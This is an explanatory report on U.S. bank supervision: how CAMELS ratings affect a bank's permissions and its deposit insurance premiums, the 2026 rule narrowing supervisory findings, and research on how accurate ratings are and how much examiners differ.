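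The law gives agencies more discretion over mergers. The Bank Merger Act requires them to consider the financial and managerial resources of the banks involved, and a poor rating is strong evidence about both. A poor rating does not automatically disqualify a bank, and regulators may welcome a healthy bank buying a troubled one. The law is stricter for mergers across state lines, where the combined bank must be well capitalized and well managed.

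A bank also needs approval to open a branch, and its rating mainly affects how long the review takes. The OCC and FDIC have long offered expedited review to "eligible" banks, which generally have a composite of 1 or 2, plenty of capital, satisfactory records on consumer protection and community lending, and no formal order against them. Some applications from eligible banks go through after a set period unless the agency intervenes. Other banks can still apply, but they wait longer, which can put them at a disadvantage when competing to buy another bank.

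Ratings also affect borrowing from the central bank. Under the Federal Reserve's long-standing guidelines, banks with composite ratings of 1 to 3 and adequate capital can generally get "primary credit," which is short-term borrowing with little review. A bank rated 4 usually has to show that it is sound despite its rating. A bank rated 5 can get only "secondary credit," which is more expensive and comes with closer oversight. Borrowing therefore becomes more expensive when a bank is most likely to need it. The Federal Reserve accepts this drawback because cheap loans could keep a failing bank open while its losses, and the eventual cost to the insurance fund, continue to grow.

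### Prompt corrective action

The harshest automatic restrictions on banks depend mainly on capital ratios and hardly at all on ratings. They come from a system called prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991 after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open. It sorts banks into five categories, from well capitalized to critically undercapitalized, and attaches restrictions to each.

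A bank is undercapitalized if it falls below any of several capital minimums, such as common equity equal to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth, and it needs permission to make acquisitions, open branches or enter new lines of business. If its capital falls further, regulators can replace its directors and executives or force a sale. A bank whose tangible equity is no more than 2 percent of its total assets is critically undercapitalized, and regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship or to justify another course.

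As an exception, a regulator can treat a bank as if it were one capital category lower if, after giving the bank notice and a hearing, it finds the bank in an unsafe condition. It can do the same if the bank has not corrected a poor rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. It cannot use this power to move a bank into the bottom category. The regulator can therefore choose to impose some of the restrictions meant for weaker banks on a bank with ample capital.

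Capital ratios are harder to dispute than an examiner's opinion and give officials less chance to delay. But they usually fall late, once the bank has recognized its losses. The bank in the previous section with a 4 for liquidity could run out of cash while all its capital ratios were still sound. Ratings can reflect that danger earlier but involve more discretion, so there is good reason to have both.

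### The 2026 rule on findings

Since November 2, 2026, a joint rule has required the OCC and FDIC to have stronger grounds before issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA) or calling a practice unsafe or unsound. The rule covers 986 institutions supervised by the OCC and 2,700 supervised by the FDIC. According to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026), it is meant to have examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation.

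A practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had relied on a looser definition that John Horne, a savings-bank regulator, gave Congress in 1966, under which it was enough that the *possible* consequences included abnormal risk or loss.

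The threshold for an MRA is a little lower. Examiners may issue one if they could reasonably expect an imprudent practice to cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. An actual violation of a banking law can also justify an MRA, but the agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations:

- repeated or widespread violations;
- violations with more than minimal effects on the bank's finances, its records or its customers;
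- violations that call for more than minimal repayments;
- misconduct or self-dealing by insiders.

On August 27, the day the agencies issued the joint rule, the OCC also proposed adding a similar distinction between substantive and technical violations to its own rules (Mondaq, 2026).

"Harm" means losses or other damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the CAMELS components except management. An examiner who finds a weak policy or a passive board can no longer issue an MRA on that basis alone. Unless the bank has also broken the law, the examiner has to show how the weakness could damage one of the other five components or the insurance fund. The definition also covers only harm to the bank or its insurer, so it would miss most of the dangers that a rating of compute operators would be meant to catch.

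Several of the 36 commenters wanted a numerical threshold, such as a 51 percent chance of harm or a set fall in capital. The agencies refused because they thought a number would give a false sense of precision. They instead require "objective facts and sound reasoning" and adjust the threshold to the bank. Damage to one line of business may be material at a large, complex bank, but at a community bank examiners will generally consider the effect on the whole institution.

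Deciding whether a weakness in a bank's cybersecurity qualifies still takes considerable judgment. The agencies say it may, depending on how likely and how severe the financial damage would be and on whether other controls make up for the weakness. Their example is operating systems that the manufacturer no longer supports, because attackers often exploit them and other controls may not readily compensate. A page missing from the bank's security manual would presumably not qualify.

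If a violation of law is too minor for an MRA, the agencies can still require the bank to correct it. Examiners can raise any other weakness below the threshold only as a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to ignore. They may not demand an action plan, track the bank's response, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank has disregarded it at several examinations. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but is moving in the same direction. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) restores nonbinding observations, which an earlier policy had eliminated, for shortcomings too minor for an MRA.

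The new limits apply to findings and orders but not to ratings. Examiners can still use the facts behind an observation to support a lower score, and they can count violations that did not lead to an MRA. The agencies had suggested requiring an MRA or an enforcement action with every downgrade to a composite 3 or worse, but they dropped the idea from the final rule and said that changes to ratings should wait for the council's revision of CAMELS. Without that requirement, a bank could for now lose its "well managed" status over weaknesses that nobody has required it to fix, which is an odd result for a rule meant to make supervision clearer.

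Critics of the rule argued that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that poor policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not shown a link between poor policies and later trouble, and that such a link did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. But the agencies offered no data of their own, so the central disagreement remains unsettled.

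The agencies tested their standard against the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 when uninsured depositors withdrew their money. They argue that throughout 2022 examiners could reasonably have foreseen a steep rise in interest rates, so the standard would have allowed an MRA over the bank's exposure to higher rates. It is harder to say whether an examiner who knew that the bank could challenge the reasoning would have issued one early enough.

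The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year because they will have fewer MRAs to deal with. Banks often hire consultants to help them respond, at hourly rates that the OCC puts at $150 to $1,200. The OCC concedes that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the largest risks.

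The rule does not cover enforcement against individual bankers, although the original proposal did. A loan officer at a very large bank could hardly ever do material harm to the whole bank, however reckless the lending. The agencies realized that, under the proposed test, such a person might have escaped any penalty and then lent just as recklessly at a smaller bank.

### How banks respond to a downgrade

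Downgraded banks tend to lend less. The council's May 2026 Federal Register notice cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, who found substantially lower loan growth at downgraded banks after trying to control for other influences. It also cites Kiser and colleagues (2016), who found that during the financial crisis, small banks that were downgraded expanded their commercial and industrial loans and commercial real estate loans less than those that kept healthy ratings.

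Such results are difficult to interpret because examiners tend to downgrade banks that already have problems. A bank with many bad loans would probably lend less even if nobody rated it, because it has less capital to spare and its local economy may be weak. The controls that Kupiec and colleagues used reduce this problem, but the lower lending could still reflect weaknesses that examiners saw and the data did not capture.

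Even if downgrades cause banks to lend less, that may be what supervisors want, since a bank with careless lending standards ought to slow down. The council, however, uses the research to argue that downgrades over immaterial process issues may have held back useful lending. For that to be true, a good share of past downgrades must have been over such issues, and banks must have responded to them as they did to downgrades over bad loans. The overall difference in loan growth does not establish either.

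Bergin and Stiroh (2021), also cited in the notice, distinguish three ways ratings work. Ratings show a bank its supervisors' view of it, reduce risk directly by triggering restrictions, and give the bank a general incentive to behave in ways that earn a good score. Any of these could reduce lending. A board may learn from a 3 that the bank's loans are worse than it believed, the bank may lose the right to expand without prior approval, or its managers may take fewer risks until the next examination in the hope of regaining a 2.

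The incentive also affects banks that have never had a downgrade, since they want to avoid one. But it works only for what examiners score. The council acknowledges that if the 2026 revision narrows what counts toward a rating, managers may neglect risk controls that no longer affect their score, and some of the neglected risks could later become material.

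## How ratings enter the price of deposit insurance

Supervisors have some choice about most consequences of a downgrade, but very little about the price of deposit insurance, because the FDIC calculates it from a published formula that includes the bank's ratings. The FDIC quotes this price, called the assessment rate, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, so a bank charged 10 basis points on a base of $1 billion pays $1 million a year.

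### Why a flat premium rewards risk

When a bank fails, the FDIC repays insured depositors from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay into. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to care how their bank lends, and will accept the same interest from a reckless bank as from a careful one. If the insurer also charges every bank the same rate, the reckless bank pays nothing extra for its risks.

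Suppose a careful bank reliably earns $10 million a year. A reckless bank with $80 million of capital earns $22 million in nine years out of ten and loses $150 million in the tenth. Its owners can lose only their $80 million, so they make an average of $11.8 million a year, more than the careful bank's owners. The insurance fund covers the other $70 million of the loss, which costs it an average of $7 million a year. With that cost included, the reckless bank earns only $4.8 million. A flat premium leaves the fund to bear this cost, while charging the reckless bank $7 million more a year would make careful lending more profitable for owners.

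For almost 60 years, the United States charged banks a flat rate for deposit insurance. Congress required risk-based premiums in 1991, in the law that created prompt corrective action, and they began in 1993. In setting them, the FDIC has to consider how likely the insurance fund is to lose money on a bank, how much it would probably lose, and how much revenue the fund needs (FDIC, *Assessments*, 2016).

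The first system sorted banks into three groups by capital and three by supervisors' evaluations. FDIC's *Assessments; New Assessment Rate Schedule for BIF Member Institutions* (1995) reproduces a schedule in which banks in the safest of the nine combinations paid 23 basis points and those in the riskiest paid 31. A bank with plenty of capital paid 3 basis points more if it fell from the best supervisory group to the middle one. In August 1995 the FDIC widened the range for members of its Bank Insurance Fund to between 4 and 31 basis points, according to FDIC's *Assessments* (1995).

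For most of the next decade, however, the law stopped the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks anything once the fund reached a certain size. Most banks paid nothing, and risk affected the premiums of only a few.

Pricing by risk returned for the whole industry in 2007, with four risk categories. From April 2009, the starting rate was 12 to 16 basis points in the safest category and 45 in the riskiest, according to the FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024). To set rates within the safest category, the FDIC used a model that estimated how likely examiners were to downgrade a bank to a composite 3 or worse within a year, according to its *Method to Derive Pricing Multipliers and Uniform Amount*. The formula the FDIC adopted in 2016 instead uses a model that predicts whether a bank will fail, which is much closer to what an insurer needs to know.

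### The formula for small banks

The 2016 formula covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets that have had federal insurance for at least five years. The FDIC multiplies each of seven financial ratios and a weighted average of the CAMELS components by its own "pricing multiplier," then adds the results to a uniform amount that is the same for every bank, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. In symbols:

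Rate = uniform amount + (m₁ × ratio₁) + … + (m₇ × ratio₇) + (m₈ × CAMELS average)

The CAMELS average is 0.25C + 0.20A + 0.25M + 0.10E + 0.10L + 0.10S, where each letter stands for a component rating. Capital and management count most. The council that owns the rating system does not define the composite as an average of the components, but the FDIC needs a number for its formula. The FDIC uses the composite separately, to set a minimum and a maximum rate.

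The table applies the formula to a hypothetical bank with $1.1 billion in assets, about $100 million of capital and a rating of 2 on every component.

| Measure | Multiplier | Bank's figure | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform amount | | | 9.352 |
| Leverage ratio (core capital as a percentage of assets) | −1.264 | 9 | −11.376 |
| Pre-tax income, percent of assets | −0.720 | 1 | −0.720 |
| Nonperforming loans, percent of assets | 0.942 | 1 | 0.942 |
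| Foreclosed real estate, percent of assets | 0.533 | 0 | 0 |
| Brokered deposits above 10 percent of assets | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
| Asset growth above 10 percent a year | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan mix index | 0.081 | 101.1 | 8.189 |
| Weighted CAMELS average | 1.519 | 2.00 | 3.038 |
| **Rate** | | | **9.425** |

The loan mix index measures how risky the bank's types of lending have been. For each type, the FDIC calculated the share of loans that small banks wrote off between 2001 and 2014, giving more weight to years with more failures. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Method to Derive Pricing Multipliers and Uniform Amount*, the rates were about 4.5 percent for construction loans, 1.6 percent for business loans and 0.7 percent for home mortgages. The bank in the table has 10 percent of its assets in construction loans, 15 percent in business loans, 25 percent in commercial property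 and 20 percent in home mortgages. Multiplying each share by its write-off rate and adding the results gives 101.1. The construction loans are the smallest of the four portfolios but account for almost half of that total.

The multipliers date from 2016. In 2023 the FDIC raised every starting rate by 2 basis points to rebuild the fund, as its *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) explains. It raised the uniform amount and the minimum and maximum rates but left the multipliers alone, so a downgrade costs the same as before.

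The bank pays its rate on an "assessment base" of average total assets minus average tangible equity. The base here is about $1 billion, so the premium is roughly $940,000 a year. A bank therefore pays on nearly everything it has borrowed, whether or not the FDIC insures it. But the FDIC judges whether the fund is adequate by comparing it with insured deposits alone. *Rethinking the reserve ratio* (Mitchell and Kleinpaste, 2026) points out that insured deposits have at times grown faster than the assessment base, as they began to do in 2022, so the fund can look weaker even if no bank has become riskier.

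### What a lower management score costs

If examiners downgrade the bank's management rating from 2 to 3 and change nothing else, its CAMELS average rises from 2.00 to 2.25. Its insurance rate rises by 0.25 × 1.519, or 0.38 basis points. On a base of $1 billion, that is about $38,000 a year.

This is a small sum for a bank that earns $11 million before tax. It adds 4 percent to the premium, as much as a fall in the leverage ratio from 9 to 8.7 percent would. A downgrade from 2 to 3 in the capital rating also costs $38,000, while the same downgrade costs about $30,000 in asset quality and $15,000 in any of the other three components. The board is likely to worry much more about losing "well managed" status.

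Because the formula uses an average, a bank whose liquidity rating falls from 2 to 4 pays only $30,000 more, the same increase as for a bank whose asset quality rating falls to 3.

The management rating's one-quarter weight in the average is disputed. The FDIC's model cannot settle the dispute because the FDIC fixed the six weights in advance and estimated a single multiplier for the whole average.

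### What a composite downgrade costs

The composite rating determines the minimum and maximum rates a bank can pay under the formula. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the rates in effect since 2023 for small banks are between 5 and 18 basis points for a composite of 1 or 2, between 8 and 32 for a 3, and between 18 and 32 for a 4 or 5. The next table shows how these limits affect three banks if only the composite changes.

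| Formula gives | Pays with a composite of 2 | Pays with a 3 | Pays with a 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 18 |
| 22 | 18 | 22 | 22 |

The middle row is the bank from the worked example. A composite downgrade from 2 to 3 does not by itself raise this bank's premium, because 9.4 lies within both ranges. A downgrade to 4 nearly doubles the premium, adding about $860,000 a year on a base of $1 billion.

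The bank in the top row has the same figures except for a leverage ratio of 13 percent. It pays the 5-point minimum. If only its management rating falls to 3, the formula still gives less than 5, so the premium stays the same. If the composite rating also falls to 3, the minimum rises to 8 and the bank pays $300,000 more on the same base. So for a small bank with excellent financial ratios, nearly all the cost of a downgrade to 3 comes from the examiner's overall judgment.

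The bottom row shows the opposite case. The formula gives this bank a rate of 22, but its good composite rating caps the rate at 18. A downgrade to 3 would remove the cap and cost the bank $400,000. The cap lets the examiners' favorable opinion override the bank's ratios, which makes sense only if examiners know something the ratios don't show.

A composite rating rarely worsens unless some of the component ratings do too. If the middle bank's asset quality, management and earnings ratings all worsen to 3, its CAMELS average rises to 2.55 and it pays about $84,000 more, whether the composite stays at 2 or worsens to 3.

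A composite of 3 can also raise the premium through the brokered deposit ratio. Brokered deposits reach a bank through an intermediary, and depositors tend to move them quickly to earn higher interest. Some are "reciprocal" deposits, which banks exchange through a network so that a large customer's money stays within the insurance limit at each bank. FDIC's *Assessment Regulations* (2018) explains that a bank may deduct reciprocal deposits from its brokered deposits only if it is well capitalized and has a composite of 1 or 2. If a bank has brokered deposits equal to 15 percent of its assets, all of them reciprocal, a downgrade to 3 raises its brokered deposit ratio from 0 to 5. That adds 1.3 basis points to the premium, or $132,000 a year on a base of $1 billion.

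A bank with long-term unsecured debt can lower its rate by up to 5 basis points, because the holders of that debt absorb losses before the insurance fund does.

For pricing purposes, a new rating takes effect on the day the regulator notifies the bank in writing, provided the FDIC agrees with the rating. If the FDIC disagrees, it uses its own rating. A bank that thinks the FDIC has assigned it the wrong rate has 90 days to ask for a review, but it must pay in the meantime. It cannot use the review to contest its CAMELS ratings, which it has to take up with the regulator that assigned them.

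### The scorecard for large banks

Banks with $10 billion or more in assets get their rates from a scorecard. Few banks of this size have failed, so there is little data for estimating a failure model like the one for small banks.

The scorecard first gives the bank a performance score of up to 100. The CAMELS average, weighted as for small banks, makes up 30 percent of this score. Another 50 percent measures how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets, based on its leverage ratio, earnings, problem loans and concentrations of risky lending. The remaining 20 percent measures how well it could withstand a loss of funding, based on its stable deposits and liquid assets.

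The FDIC uses further measures for "highly complex" institutions, which are mainly banks with at least $50 billion in assets that belong to groups with at least $500 billion. These measures include the bank's exposure to its 20 largest counterparties and the volatility of its trading revenue.

A separate loss severity score estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed, relative to the bank's domestic deposits. It can raise or lower the performance score by up to 20 percent. The FDIC may then use its judgment to adjust the total by up to 15 points for risks the scorecard does not capture.

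Deposit insurance becomes progressively more expensive as a bank's CAMELS average worsens. The FDIC converts the average, x, into a score of 25 + (20 ÷ 3) × (x² − 1), up to a maximum of 100. An average of 2.00 gives 45 and an average of 2.25 gives about 52.1. A management downgrade from 2 to 3 that moves the average between those two values adds about 2.1 points to the bank's performance score, because CAMELS makes up 30 percent of that score.

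For a bank with a total score of 50 and neutral loss severity, the downgrade raises the score to 52.1 and the rate from about 8.8 to 9.4 basis points. On an assessment base of $100 billion, the bank pays roughly $6.4 million more a year.

The composite rating affects large banks' premiums less than small banks'. Every large bank's starting rate lies between 5 and 32 basis points, whatever its composite. But a large bank with a composite of 3 or worse may pay a surcharge of up to 10 basis points if it relies heavily on brokered deposits.

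### The 2026 proposal

The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (June 2026) proposes to cut starting rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones, and to raise the dividing line between them from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. S&P Global reports that the higher line would move 76 banks from the scorecard to the small-bank formula. The composite rating would then set the minimum and maximum rates for those banks.

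Large banks could also earn a discount of up to 1 basis point by preparing for their own failure. They would get half for completing a test that shows they can quickly assemble the information a buyer would need, and half for giving the FDIC access to internal systems or service providers. On a base of $100 billion, the full discount would be worth $10 million a year, more than the management downgrade in the example costs. Neither half would depend on examiners' opinion of the bank's managers.

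The FDIC estimated that the whole package would save the industry $4 billion a year, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). In early October a Times Leader editorial, *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it*, still treated the cuts as a proposal and urged the FDIC to drop them. It argued that banks should build up the fund while they are profitable, so that the FDIC does not have to demand more in a crisis, when they can least afford it. That is a sound objection to lower premiums in general, but it has little bearing on how premiums should differ between banks. Under a uniform cut, a management downgrade would still cost a small bank 0.38 basis points.

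### What makes this pricing possible

The FDIC can put a price on a rating because it pays when an insured bank fails. Each failure costs its fund a definite number of dollars, so it can base premiums on the risk of that loss. Unlike a private insurer, the FDIC can also see the confidential ratings and replace one it disagrees with.

Banks cannot easily give up federal deposit insurance. National banks and members of the Federal Reserve System must have it, and almost every other bank needs it to attract depositors. If membership were voluntary, the safest banks might leave to avoid paying for the failures of others. The insurer would then have to charge the remaining banks more, which would drive out the safest of those.

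The insurer also needs a record of past failures. The FDIC's model uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that a small bank would fail within three years. It combines banks' financial reports from 1985 to 2011 with failures from 1986 to 2014, and uses each bank's component ratings from its latest examination in the previous 24 months. The FDIC ran the regression three times with different starting years and averaged the results. The data cover the savings and loan crisis and the 2008 financial crisis, after which more than 500 banks failed. Compute operators have no comparable insurer or record of failures.

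Premiums rise much more slowly than risk. In an example in the regulation, rates run from 3 to 30 basis points. The minimum rate applies to banks with a modeled probability of failing within three years of about 0.2 percent or less, and the maximum to those at about 70 percent or more. A bank at the upper cutoff is roughly 400 times as likely to fail as one at the lower cutoff, but its rate is only ten times as high. The FDIC chose the two cutoffs to raise about as much money from small banks as the previous system would have, so the model determines which banks pay more than others but not how much they pay in total.

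Charging the riskiest banks a premium that fully reflects their risk would probably be self-defeating. If a bank has a 70 percent chance of failing within three years and its failure would cost the insurance fund 20 percent of the bank's assets, a fair premium would be more than 4 percent of assets a year. Few healthy banks earn that much, and charging it to a weak one would bring on the failure the FDIC insures against. Supervisors therefore have to control such a bank through orders and restrictions.

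## How accurate and consistent the ratings are

Ratings affect what a bank pays for insurance and what it is allowed to do, so mistakes have serious consequences. A bad score should indicate a higher risk of failure and give supervisors information that isn't in the bank's published accounts. A bank should also get the same score whichever examiner visits. A rating system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a rule that converted each bank's capital ratio into a number from 1 to 5 would be perfectly consistent but add nothing to the accounts. A perceptive examiner might add a great deal of information but rate similar banks inconsistently.

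### Predicting failure

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential data on more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. The data cover about 10,000 banks, of which about 550 failed. The table shows the share of banks with each composite rating, counting every bank once a quarter.

| Composite | All banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within one year of failure |
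|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

Examiners usually recognize that a bank is failing, but often only when failure is close. In the last year before failure, nearly nine in ten ratings are a 4 or a 5, but over the last five years before failure, more than half are a 1 or a 2.

Almost no banks rated 1 or 2 fail within three years, compared with about 6 percent of those rated 4 and 30 percent of those rated 5. A bank rated 5 is more than 80 times as likely to fail as a bank rated 1. Most banks rated 5 survive the three years, although a 5 officially means that failure is highly probable. Some presumably raise capital or find a buyer in time.

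Correia and colleagues also calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing bank than to a randomly chosen surviving one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For failures within a year, a model based on ratings has an AUC of 0.96.

At one threshold, that model catches close to 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags around 5 percent of other banks. But only 0.29 percent of the quarterly observations come within a year of a failure, so false alarms far outnumber correct warnings. Among 10,000 observations, the model would catch about 26 of 29 failures and raise about 500 false alarms. A stricter threshold would catch about 22, with fewer than 100 false alarms. Because most warnings would still be false, a warning justifies sending examiners back to a bank but not closing it.

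Supervisors can also predict bank failures more easily because they have some control over them. In a revised version of the paper, Correia and colleagues stress that banks typically fail because supervisors decide to close them, based on their book equity (recorded assets minus debts). A rating of 5 may therefore reflect a closure that the agency is already considering. Ratings can also look less accurate than they are, because if a bad rating pushes a bank to raise capital and the bank survives, the rating counts as a false alarm.

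Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with much better ratings than most failing banks have. Correia and colleagues put its last composite rating at 2, while *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 3, with a 3 for management and a 2 for every other component. The Federal Reserve lowered the management rating in the summer of 2022, so the composite of 2 may date from before that downgrade. If *Noisy Experts?* is right, the bank still had a 2 for both liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the two areas that caused its failure.

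### What ratings add to public data

Correia and colleagues built a second model from the accounts that banks publish every quarter, using each bank's income, reliance on expensive deposits and loan growth. The next table gives each model's AUC when it predicts failures using only data from earlier years.

| When the bank fails | Ratings | Public accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
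| In 2 to 3 years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In 4 to 5 years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Ratings predict failures slightly better than the accounts do one year ahead, and clearly worse beyond that. Adding ratings to the accounts still improves forecasts two or three years ahead, but helps very little at four or five.

One reason seems to be that examiners give too little weight to rapid growth. The banks whose loans have grown fastest are the most likely to fail within five years, but their ratings are only slightly worse than those of other banks. From 2000 to 2007, while lending boomed, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed unusually low. New loans rarely go bad immediately, so a fast-growing bank can look healthy while taking on its worst risks.

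The council's Federal Register notice cites Correia and colleagues for the claim that ratings have been more informative about failure than balance sheets alone. That is true at a one-year horizon, but not at longer ones, when a bank would still have time to change course.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to examiners, who help make the public accounts accurate. Just after an examination, banks often correct reports they have already filed, and at failing banks the corrected figures are usually worse. These corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. Leaving them out hardly changes how well the accounts predict failure. But banks that expect an examiner may report more honestly in the first place, so the accounts might be much less useful if nobody checked them.

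Large banks also have share and bond prices, which reflect investors' opinions. Berger, Davies and Flannery (1998), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, compared these opinions with supervisors' assessments of large American bank holding companies. The published version uses data from 1989 to 1992. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. Overall, though, supervisors predicted changes in a company's performance less accurately than either the stock or the bond market. Supervisors care more about failure than about next year's profits, so this comparison doesn't quite test what matters most to them. Most small banks have no traded shares or bonds, so there are fewer other assessments to compare with the examiner's.

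### How quickly a rating goes stale

In the version of their study published in 2000, Berger and colleagues found that supervisors were generally less accurate than the markets, except when they had recently inspected a company on site.

Two older studies give rough estimates of how quickly ratings go out of date. Cole and Gunther (1998) found that when a bank had not been examined for more than about six months, a model based on public accounts usually predicted its survival better than its last rating did. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) found that information from an examination remained useful for 18 months to three years, though it lost its value faster at troubled banks. The findings are compatible because an old rating can be less accurate than recent accounts and still add useful information to them.

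Correia and colleagues found less sign of decay. Their comparison between ratings and accounts was much the same when they used only the dates of examinations, so that every rating was new. Their data run to 2023, and supervisors now examine troubled banks often. The average gap between examinations is 415 days, but it is 177 days at banks within a year of failure. Stale ratings are therefore a greater danger at banks that examiners believe to be healthy, which may wait 18 months for the next examination.

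### Federal and state examiners

Comparing regulators is hard because banks choose their own by picking a state or federal charter, and reckless banks may prefer different supervisors from cautious ones. One agency may therefore give worse scores only because its banks are worse.

A 1994 law created a way around this problem. It let state and federal examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months, to spare the banks two examinations in the same year. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the scores that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. Suppose the FDIC examines a bank in odd years and the state does so in even years. The bank has no reason to be in worse shape in odd years. If its odd-year scores are worse, and the pattern holds across thousands of banks, the difference must come from the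 examiners.

The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Amit Seru, one of the economists who wrote the study, said the results also held for banks rated 4 and 5.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often. The difference appeared in all six components and was largest for management. It may be larger than measured, because banks appear to have improved their balance sheets before federal visits. The average difference in scores is small, however. In the later data that Agarwal, Morais and colleagues used, federal examiners rated banks with similar accounts 0.07 points more harshly, equivalent to one full grade in 7 of every 100 examinations.

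Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues thought it unlikely that federal and state examiners complement each other, because state examiners tended to undo federal downgrades and grew more lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a thorough examination is most useful. They attributed the leniency to state regulators' concern for local economies and to shortages of money and trained staff. They found no evidence that state officials were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them.

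The rotation shows that examiners differ, but not whose ratings are more accurate. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures and costlier ones, but a weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures.

Correia and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They compared similar state-chartered banks that happened to be due for either a federal or a state examination early in the 2008 crisis. Agencies were short of staff and soon had to concentrate on banks they already knew were in trouble, so the early examinations shaped supervision for years. Banks under stricter supervision recognized more losses, paid lower dividends and made fewer loans of every kind. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect when only 3.4 percent of all the banks failed. Regulators closed the failing banks about a year sooner, and these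 failures cost the insurance fund less. The saving was about 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 23 percent.

Lenient examiners probably let some insolvent banks stay open and lose more money, but strict examiners may have closed banks that would have recovered. The lower cost to the fund doesn't show which mistake was more common, because healthier banks are cheaper to close.

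### Differences between individual examiners

*Noisy Experts?* compares lead examiners within the same state. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues used 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. They predicted each bank's composite rating from its accounts and the average rating in its state at the time, then measured how far the actual rating differed from the prediction.

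A single score that differs from the prediction proves little, since the examiner may have seen something that was not in the accounts. But banks rotate among examiners, so no examiner should keep drawing banks with more hidden problems than colleagues in the same state do. An examiner whose scores are repeatedly worse than predicted is therefore probably tough. The economists checked this and found that tough examiners did not draw banks with weaker accounts, or banks whose existing loans later went bad.

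Toughness varies across examiners with a standard deviation of 0.135 points, after a correction for the small number of examinations per examiner (about six), compared with 0.66 for all ratings. Toughness therefore accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in ratings, so most of a bank's rating does not depend on which examiner visits.

Because ratings are whole numbers, an examiner's slight leaning toward leniency or strictness can decide a borderline case. In a simulation, a bank that would get a 2 if examiners had no discretion had a 4.2 percent chance of getting a 3 or worse because of its examiner, and a 5 percent chance of getting a 1. At those rates, two examiners working independently would give the bank the same score about five times out of six.

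In the data, 6.7 percent of banks rated 2 move to a 3 at the next examination. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues infer that most rating changes could come from a change of examiner rather than a change in the bank. That may overstate the problem if the simulation treats some of what examiners learn on site as error. Federal examiners differ among themselves as much as the whole group does, and so do state examiners, which suggests that the tougher federal agencies are not the main cause of the differences.

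The rotation also helps show whether a lower rating itself makes a bank lend less, which earlier research on downgrades left open. If a bank's score is a point worse only because it was assigned a tough examiner, its capital ratio rises by about 1.8 percentage points within a year and its loan growth falls by almost 10 percentage points. Since examiners usually differ by much less than a full point, the typical effect on loan growth is a little over 1 percentage point. Banks may also prepare for the possibility of a tough examiner. In states where examiners are harder to predict, banks hold more capital and lend less, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

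Standards also shift over time. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) examines 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. Holding companies have their own rating system, so the results may not carry over exactly to CAMELS. Relative to a statistical model's predictions, examiners were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, by 0.28 points, and toughest in 2014, by 0.08 points. This 0.36-point swing is more than twice the standard deviation between individual CAMELS examiners, which makes it harder to use ratings to track the industry over time.

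### The charge of subjectivity

Critics argue that examiners have too much discretion. At a House committee hearing covered in American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*, Republican members and industry witnesses called for curtailing or abolishing the management rating. The research on examiner rotation supports the broader complaint, since a bank's score depends partly on which examiners it gets. Harsh and lenient errors don't offset each other, because a sound bank rated 3 loses privileges it deserves and a mediocre bank rated 1 escapes attention it needs.

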